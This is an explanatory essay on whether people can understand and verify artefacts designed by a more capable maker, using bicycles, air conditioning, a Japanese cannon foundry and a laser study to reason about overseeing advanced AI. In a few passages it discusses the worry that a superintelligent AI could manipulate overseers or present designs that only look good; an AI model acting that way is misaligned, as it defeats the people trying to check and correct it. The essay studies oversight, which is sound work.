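# Can humans understand and verify technology they did not invent? Comprehension as a test for overseeing advanced AI

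## The question, and what "understand" and "verify" mean in it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to judge what an AI system produces or does, and to stop or correct it based on that judgment. This is easy to picture when people know more than the system. It gets harder once the system is the better engineer, planner or mathematician, and harder still as the capability gap grows. The capability gap is how much more capable the maker of a thing is than the people who must judge it.

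Suppose a designer far more capable than any human hands over a new kind of battery that works, along with full drawings. Or suppose it hands over a plan for rebuilding a country's electricity grid, or a very long proof that a cipher is secure. The recipients could not have come up with any of these, but they have to decide whether to use them. Can they work out why the battery works, or predict what will happen once ten million households own one? If not, can they at least confirm that it won't catch fire?

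Many hopes for supervising advanced AI assume that humans can largely understand and verify technology they did not invent. Interpretability researchers try to explain a trained AI model's behaviour from its internal computations, which helps an overseer only if the overseer can follow the explanation. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, who has to recognise a good argument without having been able to construct it. A proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step of a formal proof, but somebody still has to know that the theorem it checked is the one they wanted.

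People often understand or use things they did not invent. Students follow proofs that took centuries to find, and passengers board aircraft they could not design. But the student and the passenger rely on quite different abilities, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

### Four abilities and one bicycle

Call anything made to do a job and open to inspection an artefact, whether it is a machine, a program, a plan, a proof or a trained AI model. A person faced with an artefact may be able to do any of the following:

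- invent it, that is, come up with a design that works;
- understand its mechanism: say why it does what it does, and what it would do if a part or a condition changed;
- foresee the consequences of using it, for the user and for everyone else;
- verify it: establish that it has one stated property, with or without understanding the mechanism. The exact statement of that property is the specification.

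People invented the bicycle well before anyone could explain it. Rush, in *The Bicycle Boom of the Gay Nineties*, traces it from wooden hobbyhorses with no steering, through Karl von Drais's tiller and later inventors' pedals, to the chain-driven "safety" of the late 1880s, which is basically the modern bicycle. By 1896 more than 300 American companies were making bicycles. A moving bicycle can steer itself out of a fall without a rider, but the first mathematical analyses of this self-stability came only in 1897 and 1899, according to *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects* (Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues, 2011). One was by Emmanuel Carvallo, a French mathematician, and the other by Francis Whipple, a Cambridge undergraduate. Whipple had no part in inventing the bicycle, but he understood something about it that its inventors did not.

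*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which successive participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping rail, each building on earlier attempts. According to CNRS, the French national research organisation, participants could slide four weights along the spokes, and the wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass lay. The researchers also showed participants pairs of wheels and asked them to predict which would go faster. The wheels improved as small changes accumulated, but the participants' theories did not improve, and mostly dealt with one conspicuous factor while ignoring the other. The experiment shows that people can produce a series of better designs with a poor idea of why the designs are better,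 though it is weak evidence about jet engines because positioning four weights is a small and forgiving design problem.

Verification needs even less theory. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Bicycle Requirements Business Guidance* includes a rule that a bicycle with foot brakes must stop within 15 feet when ridden at 10 miles per hour by someone weighing at least 150 pounds. An inspector can check this with a scale, a speedometer and a tape measure. The test doesn't show whether the fork will crack after a few years. Someone who can explain friction perfectly also can't know whether a particular bicycle passes until somebody rides it.

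Foreseeing a technology's consequences is different again. Historians disagree about what the bicycle changed. Some have credited it with freeing women from heavy clothing, dissolving class barriers and getting the roads paved, but Rush doubts most of these claims. Canadian cities were already laying asphalt before the boom of 1895–99, and a new bicycle still cost about $80 in 1897, more than most workers could afford. If historians can disagree about the bicycle's effects even in hindsight, nobody in 1899 could have predicted them from Whipple's equations. On the other hand, a Canadian who knew no mechanics could have predicted that the bicycle would not replace the streetcar, because it was useless in snow and bad for carrying shopping.

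Engineers have their own version of the gap between checking and foreseeing. NASA defines product verification as proving that an end product conforms to its requirements. *Systems Engineering for ITS*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, distinguishes this from validation, which checks whether the system meets the needs that people had in the first place. The guide summarizes verification as "Did we build the system correctly?" and validation as "Did we build the right system?" A product can satisfy every line of its specification and still be the wrong product if the specification's writers left something out. With a human contractor, shared common sense covers many of the omissions, but it is unclear how much of it would remain across a large capability gap.

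### What counts as understanding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) surveys philosophers' work on how understanding differs from knowledge. A person can know a single isolated fact, such as that it is raining, but understanding involves connections. On one widely held view, these are dependence relations, of which causation is the most familiar kind. Mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an engine they have never seen before, and can anticipate whether and how a change in one part will affect the others.

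One way to picture this is as a map whose points are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. A map of a bicycle's brakes might have arrows from the rider's grip to the pressure on the rim, from pressure to friction, and from friction to stopping distance, with another arrow from rain to friction. Someone can memorise all the arrows and still be unable to work out how a change in the weather affects the stopping distance. The philosopher Stephen Grimm argues that a person using such a map has to be able to change one variable and work out what happens to the rest.

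Alison Hills calls the ability "cognitive control" and illustrates it with a moral example. If someone tells me that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, I might accept this correct explanation with only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. On Hills's account, to understand it I must also be able to use that connection, for example to draw further conclusions. Strevens (2024) agrees that having a correct explanation is not enough and that one has to grasp it. For Strevens, grasping a property means being able to recognise instances of it. So if an AI system explains its design using a concept whose instances no human can learn to recognise, its overseers may be left with a true explanation that they do not understand.

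Sullivan disputes that these abilities are special, arguing in *Understanding: not know-how* that ordinary knowledge involves the same cognitive abilities. This report doesn't need to settle the dispute, because both sides expect a person who understands to be able to answer questions and draw conclusions. Asking "What would happen if…?" is therefore a reasonable test on either view.

Asking people whether they understand is a much worse test. The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and there is evidence that it is not sufficient. In *The science of cycology*, Lawson gave 81 non-experts a sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. On average, they rated their knowledge of how bicycles work at 4.6 out of 7 before the task and 4.5 after it, but 44% of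 them made at least one mistake that would have badly impaired the bicycle. The most common mistake was running the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

The bicycle also shows that understanding can be partial. The usual explanations of self-stability are that the spinning front wheel acts as a gyroscope, and that the wheel touches the ground behind the steering axis and so trails like a caster on a shopping cart. Kooijman and colleagues built a bicycle with counter-rotating wheels to cancel the gyroscopic effect, and with its front contact point 4 millimetres ahead of the steering axis. It recovered when they knocked it sideways at speeds above 2.3 metres per second, so neither feature is necessary. They also found designs that have both features but are unstable at every speed, so the two together aren't sufficient either.

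They could offer mathematics instead. A bicycle's equations of motion yield numbers called eigenvalues, which determine whether a wobble grows or dies away. The bicycle is stable when all of them have negative real parts. The researchers found "no simple physical explanation" for this condition. They could explain part of the behaviour. In their design, the low front mass tends to fall faster than the rest of the frame, which turns the wheel into the fall. They could calculate why any given design steers by the right amount at the right moment, but they could not put the reason into words. They understand a great deal by the what-if test, but they plainly wanted something more. People's understanding of very complex artefacts may well be mostly like this.

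### Opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that matter for justifying the result (Humphreys 2009, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*). The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. His main example is the computer simulation, which runs through so many steps so quickly that no person or group can in practice reproduce them.

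Opacity is always relative to someone. One mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down. Opacity can also go away with time. Humphreys grants that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now need a simulation, the opacity between model and result would disappear. How much is *essentially* opaque seems to depend on what counts as part of a person's nature. Somebody with unlimited paper and a few million years could work through the simulation by hand, so the claim that it is essentially opaque is much stronger if human nature includes a human lifespan.

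People may understand an opaque artefact well enough at a coarser level while most of its steps stay hidden, and opening it up completely does not guarantee that anyone will understand it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Every step would be open to inspection, but the output would be a mountain of tape in which nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature. A plumber understands a fair amount about water without tracking any molecules.

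Humphreys uses the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the problem of how humans can understand and evaluate methods, such as simulation, that go beyond their own abilities. The question about AI is similar, with the large difference that an AI might try to persuade people to accept its output, while a simulation does not.

### What changes the answer

"Can humans understand it?" has no single answer until one says which humans, and under what conditions.

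It matters who has to understand the technology. In Lawson's bicycle task, 9% of 68 cycling experts made a drawing error, compared with 44% of the first group of non-experts. A society can also understand an artefact collectively even if no single member understands all of it. Whether that is good enough depends on who decides to use the artefact and whether they get the parts of that understanding they need.

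*Time* matters as well. People rode bicycles for decades before Whipple analyzed their stability, and another century passed before Kooijman and colleagues built their counterexample. That delay was acceptable because people could easily try out a bicycle and its failures were small, but they may have only weeks to make a decision about a new AI system.

*Help* covers notes, instruments, computers and other AI systems. Kooijman and colleagues relied on numerical calculation and cut Whipple's model from 25 parameters to eight so that they could understand what was happening.

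Another question is whether the learner has a *teacher*. The classicist Myles Burnyeat thought that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer the way knowledge does. I can let you know the time of a train by telling you, but you may hear a lecture on diabetes and still not understand it. Grimm replies that understanding sometimes passes very easily. If you ask why I am late and I say "traffic", you understand at once because you already have the concepts you need. On this view, the hard part is supplying the prerequisite facts, laws and concepts, which would be the main obstacle to explaining an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. Teaching can also do harm. In the wheel experiment, passing theories down the chain had no noticeable effect on the pace of improvement, and because the theories were wrong, they narrowed what later participants tried and affected how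 well they understood the wheel.

Those participants were sincere, but a teacher may not be, so the last condition is the teacher's *honesty*. Suppose faulty wiring burned down your house, nearly every available source gives a plausible but false explanation, and you happen to ask the one that tells the truth. Duncan Pritchard and Hills hold that you then understand why the house burned down, even though your luck keeps you from *knowing* it. Even if they are right, an overseer in that position would feel just as confident after asking one of the other sources. Anyone who has to act on an AI system's explanation needs some reason to believe it that does not come from the system. This is a large part of why verification matters even to people who think they understand.

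### Two opposed answers

The optimistic answer is that humans can understand and verify technology they did not invent. According to the universality argument, any mind that can create explanations can grasp any explanation, given time and aids. A superior designer would then be ahead of us only in speed and memory, and could teach us what we don't yet understand. Where teaching takes too long, people can check the properties they care about, since checking a thing is usually much easier than making it.

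Pessimists doubt each part of this. Some concepts may be permanently beyond human minds, which philosophers call cognitive closure. Even if none are, people may have to make the decision long before they have finished learning. And the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagree sharply over whether checking is easier than inventing. Yudkowsky doubts that people can reliably tell a good design from one that only looks good to them, especially when the designer chooses what they see.

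## What a design leaves unsaid: explaining an air conditioner to the thirteenth century

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people in the thirteenth century could see a correct design for an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine exploits laws of physics they don't know about. He calls such a machine "magic" from their point of view. He used the example to argue that people understand their own minds so poorly that a superintelligent AI could manipulate them in ways they wouldn't understand even if they saw its strategy.

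In the example, the readers get a correct design in advance and nobody is trying to fool them, but they have no teacher. The example therefore shows that a design doesn't supply the knowledge needed to understand it. It doesn't show that the readers couldn't acquire that knowledge, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it does. In the same piece, he says that none of the problems he lists is impossible to solve in principle. He thinks that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build a safe superintelligence within six months.

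A textbook is a form of teaching. So how long would the textbook on air conditioners have to be?

### The lessons

An air conditioner carries heat out of a room by driving a fluid, the refrigerant, around a closed loop:

1. Compression: a pump with an electric motor squeezes refrigerant vapour, which makes it hot.
2. Condensation: the vapour flows through a coil outdoors. It is hotter than the outdoor air, so it loses heat to that air and turns to liquid.
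3. Expansion: the liquid passes through a narrow opening into a stretch of pipe where the pressure is low. Some of it boils at once, which chills the rest.
4. Evaporation: the cold liquid flows through a coil indoors and boils away, taking the heat it needs from the room's air. The vapour then returns to the pump.

A medieval scholar could follow the drawing of the pipes but would be baffled by a liquid that boils in a cold pipe and condenses in a hot one. It can do this because a liquid's boiling point depends on its pressure. R-134a, a common refrigerant, boils at about 5°C under three and a half times atmospheric pressure, but at about 50°C under thirteen times atmospheric pressure. The pump and the narrow opening keep the two coils at different pressures, so the refrigerant boils at a temperature lower than the room's and condenses at a temperature higher than the street's.

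*Compressing a gas heats it.* A craftsman could bore a narrow cylinder in horn or hardwood, close one end, and fit a greased piston with a scrap of tinder at its tip. Slamming the piston down lights the tinder. If air is compressed too fast to lose heat, its absolute temperature rises from T₁ to T₂ = T₁ × (V₁/V₂)^0.4, where V₁ and V₂ are the volumes before and after. Air at 20°C compressed to a twentieth of its volume would reach about 700°C. A real piston leaks and loses some heat, but tinder ignites at a much lower temperature.

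*Air has pressure, and boiling depends on it.* Medieval scholars explained suction by saying that nature abhors a vacuum, so the teacher has to replace that theory. The teacher fills a metre-long glass tube with mercury, which alchemists had, and upends it in a dish of more mercury. The column drops and settles at about 76 centimetres. On a mountain it stands lower, which is hard to explain if nature abhors a vacuum equally everywhere. Next, the teacher boils water in a round flask until steam has driven out most of the air, takes it off the fire, stoppers it and pours cold water over the outside. The cold condenses the steam, the pressure falls, and the water inside starts to boil again.

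*Boiling takes up heat without raising the temperature.* This heat is called latent heat. To observe the effect, the class needs a thermometer, which a glassblower can make from a bulb and a thin stem partly filled with distilled wine, or with mercury, which is safer for boiling water. Over a steady fire, a pot of water that takes ten minutes to go from 20°C to boiling then takes more than an hour to boil dry, and the thermometer doesn't rise while it boils. Distillers would already have seen the reverse, since the water that cools a still gets hot as the vapour condenses. People who kept drinking water cool in unglazed jars were also using latent heat.

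The best demonstration combines these lessons. Alchemists with the right recipe could make ether from distilled wine and an acid made from vitriol. If the teacher pumps out the air above the ether, it boils at room temperature and gets cold enough to freeze water around it. William Cullen did this in Scotland in the 1750s. The pump would be the hardest part to make, but a brass syringe with leather washers and flap valves might work.

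*Electricity can turn a motor.* If the scholar stacks discs of copper and iron with brine-soaked cloth between them, joins the two ends with a wire, and holds the wire over a compass needle, the needle swings. Getting from there to a motor takes many more steps, but the scholar can skip most of them, because the motor only turns the pump and a waterwheel could do that instead.

A good student might get through this course in a month or two. Europeans took nearly two centuries to discover what it teaches, from Torricelli's mercury tube in the 1640s to Ørsted's compass needle in 1820. The course is shorter because the teacher knows which experiments to do and which theories to ignore.

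At the end, the scholar could show an understanding of the mechanism by working out the answers to what-if questions, such as whether a sealed room would get cooler with both coils inside it. It would get warmer, because one coil gives out all the heat that the other takes in, plus the energy that drives the pump.

The scholar still couldn't build the machine, which needs tight seals, a refrigerant and a good deal of metalworking, or foresee all its consequences. Around 1930 manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because they didn't catch fire or poison people. Chemists first warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy the ozone layer. The scholar couldn't have learned this by studying the refrigeration cycle, and the refrigerant's inventors didn't know it either.

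The lessons also depend on the teacher being honest and on humans being able to learn every missing idea, which some philosophers doubt for ideas much further from our own. Nobody has ever taught this course, but people have tried to learn a technology from documents written by others who were well ahead of them.

### A cannon foundry from a book

In 1850 Saga, a feudal domain in southwestern Japan, shared the duty of guarding Nagasaki against foreign ships and wanted many large iron cannon. Japanese founders had no way to melt enough iron at once. European founders used a reverberatory furnace, which burns fuel in one chamber and melts metal in another, with a tall chimney to create a draft. Saga's scholars knew about it from Ulrich Huguenin's 1826 book on casting methods at the royal iron-cannon foundry in Liège. According to *築地反射炉跡の復元鉄製大砲* (2002), an article in the city newsletter 市報さが,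 all the reverberatory furnaces that Japanese domains built in this period were based on that one book, which was in Dutch and had few drawings.

Sugitani Yōsuke, who was in charge of the technical work, had helped translate the book (市報さが, *杉谷雍助と築地反射炉*, 2005). The domain also recruited swordsmiths and metal casters without regard to social status (Saga Museum, *Picture of the Tsuiji reverberatory furnace*). Sugitani kept a log of the first 16 firings, and the city's board of education (佐賀市教育委員会) summarizes it in *幕末佐賀藩の鋳鉄関連施設* (2010).

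The crew loaded 900 kilograms of iron for the first firing. Half of it melted, but only about 30 kilograms came out of the tap hole. At the second firing, half of the iron stayed in the furnace. The third and fourth failed too. Huguenin had written, in a book that the crew's own chief had helped translate, that iron turns to something like thick syrup if the furnace isn't hot enough. Sugitani noted that Huguenin was right. Even with this correct description, the crew didn't know what it meant in practice until they saw it happen.

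The fifth firing produced a gun, although a fifth of the iron still went bad. After that the iron gradually improved. The crew learned to stir unmelted lumps into the molten metal. They tried moulding sand from Amakusa, which was poor, and then a local sand that potters used in their kilns, which worked well. Huguenin could hardly have told them about either sand. They also fired test guns with increasing charges until the guns burst, then inspected the broken metal. The gun from the sixth firing burst at 3.38 kilograms of powder and the one from the seventh at 3.75. At the fourteenth firing, about a year and a half after the first, Sugitani was satisfied with how the iron flowed. He judged that the resulting gun was not yet equal to a Western one, but not far behind.

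Saga didn't copy everything in the book. European foundries bored their cannon with steam power, but Saga used a waterwheel, as the Saga Museum's *Model of boring machine of cannons* shows. Like the medieval scholar with the pump, Saga could replace a prerequisite with something familiar.

Saga still needed a teacher after it had succeeded. In 1854 Sugitani and a colleague got permission to enter the Dutch trading post in Nagasaki, where they showed the Dutch raw iron and broken castings and asked whether the iron was suitable. In 1857 two of Saga's guns burst at a battery near Edo, now Tokyo, and Saga's investigators suspected the composition of the iron. The next year, Dutch visitors asked why the guns were so thick and were told that Saga's casting was not yet good enough and the extra metal was a precaution, according to 佐賀市教育委員会. Adding extra metal was a sensible way to use a technology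 that Saga only partly understood.

In 1855 the domain of Chōshū, on Japan's main island, sent four men to Saga to learn about the furnace. Saga refused to share its secrets, and one of the men came home with rough sketches but no detailed instructions. Chōshū finished a furnace in 1856, but it failed, according to Japan's land and transport ministry (MLIT).

This is decent evidence that people can learn a technology from a correct document written by strangers. But the gap in knowledge was much smaller than in the air conditioner example. Saga's casters had worked with molten metal all their lives and were missing a method, not basic laws of nature. A failed furnace is also easy to recognise, and the crew could fail four times before getting their first gun. Yudkowsky's six months with a future textbook looks optimistic next to Saga's year and a half with a real one. His main worry, though,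 is a technology so dangerous that the first serious failure kills everybody, so people couldn't keep trying as Saga's crew did.

### What the makers don't know they know

Saga's crew might have progressed faster if someone from Liège had stood beside the furnace. Much of a craft is tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by working together and that nobody has written down, or perhaps could. The sociologist Harry Collins looked for it among physicists who were all trying to build the same laser.

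A Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, in early 1970. Eighteen months later, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, 1974). These were laser physicists, so the capability gap was very small. Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from people who already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one. Another group made what they believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but they gave up when it didn't work.

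Collins gives an example of what the papers left out in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A large, heavy capacitor feeds the laser's top electrode. The circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are, so someone working from it would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The lead to the electrode would then be so long that its inductance, which is a resistance to rapid changes in current, would stop the laser from firing. Visitors to a working laboratory would see a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode and would build one like it.

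The people who had built the laser couldn't add the missing details to their papers because they didn't know which details mattered. One told Collins he had four conflicting theories of how it worked. Builders also insisted on details that didn't matter. One source laboratory supplied equations for the exact shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found this impossibly difficult, but another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both sets of electrodes worked perfectly. Collins thinks better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

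This is a problem for the part of Yudkowsky's example that grants a correct design. A correct design can still leave out something essential, and an honest designer may not notice. A very capable AI might be better at noticing, but it would be explaining the design to people whose workshops and habits differ from what it takes for granted, which is when details like the four-foot lead get overlooked.

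How much this matters for oversight depends on what the overseers have to do. People who only want to judge a laser don't need the skill to build one, but they do need a way to tell whether it works. This was easy with the TEA laser, because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins then tried to study early gravitational wave detectors in the same way but couldn't, because the physicists themselves disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything. With a technology like that, someone who lacks the makers' tacit knowledge can't easily tell whether a copy fails because it was built badly or because the idea behind it is wrong.

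Collins is cautious about generalizing from the laser case. He chose it partly because it was likely to show tacit knowledge well. The field was new, so the physicists hadn't learned the relevant skills as students, and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus. Documents can also improve. By the time he wrote, one article had appeared with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to build a laser from it, and began by phoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct.

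### Running out of years

Even with a patient teacher, excellent documents and somebody from the foundry always on the phone, the learner still has to spend time studying. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the "burden of knowledge". Inventors have to study to reach the frontier of what people know, and if each generation adds to that knowledge, the next has more to learn. They can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower field, but those who learn a narrower field need teammates who know the rest.

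*The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) looked for both responses in 2.9 million US patents granted between 1963 and 1999. The records include inventors' names from 1975 but not their ages, so Jones looked up birth dates on a public website and found about 55,000.

- The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. To avoid counting people whose earlier patents predated the data, Jones included only those whose first recorded patent came after 1985, when they were between 25 and 35.
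- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999, and it rose in every one of 36 fields of technology.
- Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields from one patent to the next. Jones reads this as a 6% increase in specialization per decade.

Teams have kept growing. *The Team-Based Reality of Modern Innovation* (Crouch, 2024) reports an average of 3.2 inventors per patent in 2024.

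Jones estimated how much earlier knowledge lies behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them tend to have bigger teams, but surprisingly, their inventors are hardly any older at their first invention. In 31 of the 36 fields, including furniture and nuclear technology, the average age at first invention is about 29.

Jones explains this with a model in which the education an inventor needs is E = (b × D)^ε. Here D is the depth of knowledge in a field, b is the breadth of it that the person learns, and ε is a positive number that sets how steeply E rises. People choose between fields, and none will accept many more years of training for the same income. As a result, b × D is about equal across fields, so in a field with twice the depth each person learns half the breadth. Inventors in deeper fields therefore specialize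 more narrowly and work in bigger teams instead of training longer.

The age result is the weakest of these. Jones points out that the inventors whose birth dates he could find were not a random sample, although adjusting for the differences he could observe changed little. Inventors might also start later for other reasons, such as employers wanting more degrees, or work in bigger teams because travel and communication are cheaper. The results for teams and specialization rest on far more data and appear in nearly every field, so a few unusual industries are unlikely to be responsible.

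Whether a person can catch up with a machine's inventions depends on how fast the prerequisites grow compared with how fast the person can learn. Suppose a student is G years of study behind, and each year adds another g years' worth of material. They catch up after G / (1 − g) years if g is less than 1, and never if it is 1 or more. Jones's figure of 0.66 years per decade would make g about 0.07, or 24 days of extra study a year. This estimate is crude and probably too low, because inventors were also narrowing what they learned. At that rate, a student who starts ten years behind catches up in less than eleven years. The same student would need twenty years if g were 0.5 and a hundred if it were 0.9. In the last case they would die before catching up, even though they could have learned any one of the ideas.

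An AI that does research quickly could raise g a lot. But overseers have some advantages over Jones's inventors. They need only the prerequisites of the design in front of them, not the whole frontier, and following an idea takes less preparation than adding to it. Old knowledge also stops being necessary. UCLA Anderson Review reports an argument by Esposito that ideas depreciate, so economic models may overstate how much new inventors have to learn. For example, Saga's muzzle-loading cannon were based on methods from the 1820s and already out of date, and the domain later bought breech-loading Armstrong guns from Britain, according to 市報さが. Nobody had to master Huguenin's furnace before learning to fire an Armstrong gun, though understanding why the gun held together would still have required learning a good deal about iron.

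## Whether there are ideas no human could grasp

Calculating how long a student needs to catch up assumes that a human mind can grasp any idea given enough time. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that it can. The philosopher Colin McGinn, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the astronomer Martin Rees expect that humans will never grasp some ideas.

### Deutsch's argument

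Deutsch makes his case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and, more briefly, in a podcast interview, Patel's *David Deutsch*. It goes roughly like this:

1. The human brain is a universal computer. With enough time and memory, it can run any program that any computer can run.
2. Every other mind, whether alien or artificial, is a physical process, and a universal computer can simulate any physical process.
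3. So our hardware can fall short of another mind's only in speed and memory, and we can add more of both.
4. The ability to create explanations is all or nothing. Any mind that has it can reach every explanation that any other mind can reach.

If all four are true, no AI system could have an explanation that is permanently closed to us.

Deutsch admits that speed matters. The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and for some lists a person would need longer than the age of the universe to find it. But he thinks we can always raise this kind of limit. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he told Patel, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

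He treats specialised brain parts the same way. Suppose mathematical insight depends on one part of the brain, and somebody is born without that part. It would have affected the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the right signals could replace it.

The first three premises are about running programs, and a person can run a program without understanding it. To work out the next word of a language model with 100 billion parameters by hand, a clerk would have to do about 200 billion multiplications and additions. At ten seconds each, these would take about 63,000 years, and the clerk would then know the word but not why the model produced it.

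Rees makes this objection in *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, an essay reprinted by Confluence. His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape that comes from a very short rule. For each point c in the complex plane, z starts at 0 and repeatedly becomes z² + c. If z never grows without limit, c belongs to the set. A cheap computer can draw the shape, but nobody could picture it from the rule alone.

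Rees is right that computing something isn't the same as grasping it. But the Mandelbrot set is a poor example of something humans *can't* grasp, because mathematicians have explained much of it since they first saw it. Its large heart-shaped body, for instance, consists of the values of c for which z settles to a single number. That number must satisfy z = z² + c, and z will settle there only if small errors shrink at each step, which requires |2z| < 1. So the body is every c = z − z² with |z| < ½, and plotting its edge gives the heart.

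The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. Deutsch's book, as The Deep Dish's *Book review* summarizes it, treats any limit on what explainers can explain as an appeal to the supernatural. In the interview he says, more mildly, that anyone can claim a problem is beyond us, so people who do should explain why. Mathematicians meet this standard when they prove that no procedure can settle certain questions, but people who merely warn against hubris don't. The demand seems fair, but asking pessimists for a better argument doesn't establish that there are no limits. Deutsch calls his own view a philosophical theory that no experiment could prove wrong.

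Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody rewired it neuron by neuron. If so, apes already have adequate hardware, and nobody can teach them quantum mechanics because they lack software that can extend itself by learning. Deutsch's argument requires that human software can extend itself without limit, and the theory of computation doesn't establish whether it can.

Deutsch also uses the word "aids" broadly, to include extra hardware that works as part of the brain. People who have to judge an AI system this year have notebooks, computers and colleagues. Even if Deutsch is right about humans with unlimited extra brain hardware, it doesn't follow that he is right about people judging AI now.

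### The case for limits

McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* defines cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron.

McGinn imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived, to show how such a limit might feel from the inside. This mind could never form the idea of an atom, so if it noticed that water boils away and wondered where it goes, it would stay puzzled forever. Human minds aren't so limited, but they too must work on some principles, and McGinn sees no guarantee that those principles let us solve every problem we can notice.

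McGinn thinks humans cannot grasp the property of the brain that explains consciousness. Part of his argument is that having a full theory of how a bat's brain produces its experiences would require us to grasp what it is like to find one's way by echoes, and we can't. That requirement is open to doubt, since a doctor can understand a fever without having one. McGinn would reply that fever is different, because a theory of the bat's experience has to use the concept of that experience.

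He concedes that centuries of failure are only suggestive, and he gives some weight to how deeply the problem baffles us. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that bafflement is evidence that people find something unintuitive, not that they will fail to reach the true theory of it. People can have the true theory and find that it never clicks. Physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions but find it very hard to make sense of a particle in two places at once. Mathematicians can't picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, but they know that it has 32 edges and 24 square faces.

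A theory that never becomes intuitive may be good enough for overseers, as long as they can use it to work out what would happen if a part changed.

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) argues from biology that human understanding has limits, and calls their existence a "truism". The genes that let us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects our mental abilities to be limited in the same way. Rats can't learn a maze whose correct turns follow the prime numbers, however much training they get, because they lack the concept. Elsewhere, Chomsky calls the questions our minds are equipped to answer "problems" and the rest "mysteries", a division that depends on the species.

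He also replies to Deutsch directly. People may go on finding better explanations forever, he argues, but an infinite supply can still leave things out, just as the infinitely many English sentences include none in Greek. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that endless progress must eventually reach everything. It works less well against Deutsch's claim about universal computers, which can run every program. The example also doesn't show a limit on what people can understand, since English speakers can learn Greek.

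Chomsky's best historical case is gravity. Galileo and his contemporaries thought a theory was intelligible only if a craftsman could, in principle, build a machine that worked that way. Newton's gravity acted across empty space without contact, which Newton called an absurdity. According to Chomsky, physicists never understood gravity in the old sense, and instead lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to making theories about it intelligible. Einstein's theory of 1915 complicates his case because it removed action at a distance. In that theory, mass curves the space and time around it, and the effect spreads at the speed of light. But the theory still doesn't meet Galileo's standard, because a craftsman couldn't build a machine that worked that way.

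Rees (2010) writes in *In the beginning* that some of reality may be beyond us, "just as surely as Einstein's ideas would baffle a chimpanzee." He calls his view a hunch, and expects the first limits to human understanding to appear with very complex systems, above all our own brains. Deutsch paraphrases him as saying that humans can comprehend quantum mechanics and apes can't, so extraterrestrials might comprehend something that we can't.

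### What would count as evidence

It is hard to give an example of an idea that no human can grasp, because describing it well enough would mean partly grasping it. Things we don't know are easy to find, but Vlerick and Boudry explain why most of them don't count. We can't observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe because of where we are, and a cleverer creature here couldn't either. Nor could it predict a truly random event. For an idea to be closed to humans, the obstacle has to lie in the mind and be both permanent and complete.

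Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, want believers in closure to show that no possible combination of aids, including aids that don't exist yet, would bring us any closer to an answer. They also point out that to be sure we will never understand consciousness, McGinn has to know what consciousness is like, what the human mind is like, and why the two don't match.

Nobody could ever fully meet that standard, so optimism becomes about as hard to refute with evidence as mysterianism, the pessimists' position. Weaker evidence is possible, and AI has made it easier to look for. Suppose an AI system reliably sorts things into two groups, and people still can't do better than chance after years of teaching, with good instruments and every opportunity to study the system. We would then have reason to at least suspect that the distinction is one humans can't grasp.

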